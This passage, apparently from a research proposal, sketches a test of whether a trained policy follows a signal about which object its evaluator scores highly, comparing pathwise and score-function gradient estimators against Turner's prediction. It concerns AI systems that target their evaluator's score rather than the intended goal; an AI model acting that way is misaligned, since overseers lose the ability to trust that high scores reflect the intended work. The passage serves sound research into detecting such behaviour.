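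A second version could test whether the policy responds to information about its evaluator. During training, each level would include a signal showing which of several objects the evaluator scores highly, usually the intended one. At test time, the signal would indicate an object other than the intended one. A policy that follows the signal even for new combinations of objects would be doing more than repeating actions that once scored well. Researchers could check the test on a system with a known target, such as one that queries the evaluator before every action. Højmark and colleagues did a similar check with models they had deliberately trained to please one authority.

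If the pathwise policy followed the evaluator more often than the score-function policy with the same training score, the choice of gradient estimator would matter to Turner's prediction. If both followed it equally often, the evaluator, the training levels or what the policy can observe would more likely explain their behavior.
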